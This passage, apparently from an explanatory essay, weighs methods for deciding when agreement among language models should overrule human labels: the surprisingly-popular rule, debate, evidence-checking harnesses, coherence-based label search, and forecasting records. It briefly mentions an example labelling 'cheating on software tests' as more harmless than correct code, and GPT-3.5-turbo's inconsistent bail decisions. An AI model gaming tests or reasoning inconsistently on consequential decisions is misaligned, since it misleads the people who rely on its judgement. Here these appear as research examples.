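Over 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and made 14% fewer on general knowledge.

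The rule works only if a minority of the panel is better informed than the rest. If no model on the panel gives the labelled answer, that answer can't get more votes than predicted. The rule could therefore save a label from a contrary-majority filter but never from an all-fail filter. Prelec and colleagues also claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, which will be wrong if that evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List's jury model has the same limit.

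The rule has done worse with language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) calculated predictions of the models' answers from how often the models agreed over many questions, instead of asking the models to predict each other's answers. The Harrisburg minority knows that most people get that particular question wrong, and an average over many questions can't capture this. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this version gives the correct answer a lower expected score than majority voting does. In a simulation with four models and two possible answers, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 85% for majority voting.

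Ai and colleagues' methods use the same statistics to favour more reliable models. They usually beat majority voting but did not overcome errors that several models shared. On 13,886 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, so the right answer could get at most two votes. Majority voting was right on 17% of these questions, and the best of their methods was right on 25%.

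*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used three models' predictions about one another's marks. The original rule is designed for a large panel, so the study used a variant and treats the results as exploratory. The car-wash question would make a good test of the original rule. One of the seven models, or 14%, gave the right answer, "drive". If the models had predicted, on average, that fewer than 14% would say "drive", the rule would have chosen it over the other six models' answer.

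### Debate

In a debate, one model argues for the label, another argues for the panel's answer, and a judge who could not answer the question alone decides between them. This could help if spotting a bad argument is easier than finding the answer. The car-wash question suits debate well because the model defending "drive" only has to point out that the car would still be at home if the owner walked. Nananukul and Kejriwal used part of this method by telling their second reviewer to defend the published label.

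Debate is less promising when the argument for the label is long or nobody has found it yet. In early 2026, a model defending 2 as the value of ω could have cited fifty years of falling upper bounds, while one defending 9/4 would have had no argument to give. The debaters may also share a mistaken belief, and then neither will challenge it.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists debate among the methods that have matched training on true labels without using any, and treats it as one of several ways to find the answers that are jointly most likely according to the model. If that is right, a debate between copies of one model will tend to favour the answer that best fits the model's other beliefs. That helps correct a careless mistake, like the one in the car wash example, but not a false belief that fits everything else the model has learned.

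### Looking for evidence against a consensus

A judge with access to source documents can do more than compare arguments. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. They then compared the attempts with the benchmark's *rubric*, a list of points a good answer should contain. All ten attempts took the same position on 917 points, and 34% of these positions were wrong according to the rubric. The attempts disagreed on another 775 points. At least one attempt was right on 74% of those, but the most common answer was right on only 47%.

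A contrary-majority filter with these ten attempts as its panel would discard every rubric item they unanimously contradicted. The 34% is about 310 points, but in some of these cases every attempt left the point out, so there was no rival answer to vote for. Some rubric items may also be wrong, and another model did the grading. Still, a unanimous answer from ten samples of a strong model was not enough to overrule an expert's rubric.

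VeriHarness, Zhang, Han and colleagues' system, checks both kinds of claim against the files that came with the task. In their example, a company's annual revenue is $100 million in two attempts and $120 million in a third.

- One copy of the model examines the disagreement. It finds that the first two attempts used a draft report and the third used the final one, so 120 million is right.
- A second copy looks for mistakes in what all three attempts share. It finds that the company reports in euros, not dollars.
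- A third copy combines the findings and corrects the answer.

Voting would have got both the amount and the currency wrong. VeriHarness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score over five benchmarks from 49.6 to 56.1. The average was 54.3 with only the first kind of check and 52.6 with only the second.

The second kind of check never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of the misses, the model checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step. VeriHarness can learn new checking instructions from its failures. In separate runs on two benchmarks, it learned not to treat a recalculation that matches the other attempts as confirmation, since a model that repeats its own reasoning will usually repeat the mistake.

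The same procedure would suit disputed labels, with the label as one of the candidate answers. It could have resolved the stroke question from PubMedQA, at least as to what the paper concluded, because someone could read the paper. It can't help when no document contains the answer.

### Labels that fit together

Another approach ignores the human labels and searches for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model as a whole. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version *internal coherence maximization*. It gives a set of labels *D* the score

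*U*(*D*) = α × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to the labels in the set when it predicts each one from all the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct. The weight α sets the balance between *P*(*D*) and *I*(*D*).

One example has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Only one statement in each opposing pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set that favours honesty and correct code scores highest, because the model assigns each of those two judgments a higher probability when given the other.

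A real dataset has too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, fixing contradictions along the way. It keeps changes that raise the score and, especially early on, some that lower it.

| Task | Trained on coherent labels | Trained on true labels | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
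| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5%, trained on human labels |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 60%, people answering directly |

In the last row, the models really did outperform people. The true labels come from what the authors said about themselves, so they don't depend on anyone's ability to guess. If a team had used the annotators' guesses as labels, siding with the coherent set would have corrected many more labels than it made wrong.

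Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method could not solve. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and labelled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in every pair. The coherent labels matched this person's preferences no better than chance. A filter that discarded labels contradicting the coherent set would have removed about half of the original labels, even though all of them were correct for this person. Like the confidence loss in weak-to-strong experiments, coherence can only bring out what a model has already learned.

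### Coherent with the truth or with what people believe

A different problem arises when a model could produce more than one coherent set of labels. Researchers working on *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to reveal what it knows, have long worried about this. A model that has learned to predict human writing needs some representation of what people believe as well as of what is true. Labels for what is true and labels for what people would say is true agree on most questions, and each set fits together well, so a search for coherence might find either. The two sets differ where people are wrong, and those are the questions that matter here. For ω in early 2026, the set of labels for what people would say is true would have contained the answer 2.

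*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods that work without labels get distracted in this way. In one experiment, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Most methods followed whichever feature stood out most to the model. They sorted the political statements well by political leaning but did badly when the prompt asked for factual accuracy.

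Combining several methods or adding labelled examples from an easier task only partly helped. The experiments on distracting features used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answered without step-by-step reasoning, so a stronger model might do better.

The TruthfulQA result is evidence on the other side. The benchmark's questions are about popular falsehoods, and the coherent labels were nearly as useful as the true ones, so the search had not simply found what most people believe. But writers had already corrected these falsehoods in print, and Wen and colleagues could not rule out that the benchmark was in the model's training data. A model would have neither kind of help with a misconception that nobody has noticed yet.

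### What agreement is worth with and without an outside check

How much weight to give a panel depends on whether something other than opinion can eventually show that it was wrong.

| Kind of label | What can settle it | What it is worth when the panel contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A formal proof, if someone finds one | A reason to look for a proof of either answer |
| Code | Running programs, plus a judgement of what the task requires | A reason to check the tests |
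| Forecasts | The event | As much as the panel's record on similar questions |
| Values | No outside event or calculation | Evidence of what the models have in common |
| Strategy and long-run effects | Events that may come too late or never happen | Unknown, because the panel has no comparable record |

In maths and code, a vote can help decide which labels to check first, but deleting a label on the vote alone skips a check that could have been made. Human labels may also be most worth keeping in these subjects. Wen and colleagues trained one assistant with coherent labels and another with high-quality human labels. The first scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, and they suspect it scored lower there because the human labels are better in those subjects.

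A team can use forecasts to measure how reliable agreement among models is. Suppose a panel of models has unanimously contradicted an expert's yes/no prediction 200 times, and events have proved the panel right 180 times. The next time it does so on a similar question, it has about a 90% chance of being right. The events must have happened after the models' training ended, or the record will partly reflect outcomes the models remember. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 models on 254 questions from prediction markets. The largest models seemed to be 35.8% better than the smaller ones, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

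A team can't build up such a record for questions about values. The label may accurately record a minority preference even if most models disagree with it. A confident verdict from the models isn't evidence that the question has a correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of maths solutions and political value judgements, and none was reliably confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics.

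After a strategic decision, people can often see only the consequences of the option they chose. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have committed another crime if released. Consistency checks still work in such cases. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. That is enough to distrust the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a human decision to grant bail was right.

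A team that uses a panel's record in mathematics or forecasting to judge a label about strategy is assuming that the models share errors about as often in both areas. The team can't check this by counting the models' shared errors on strategy, because that would require answers that nobody has.
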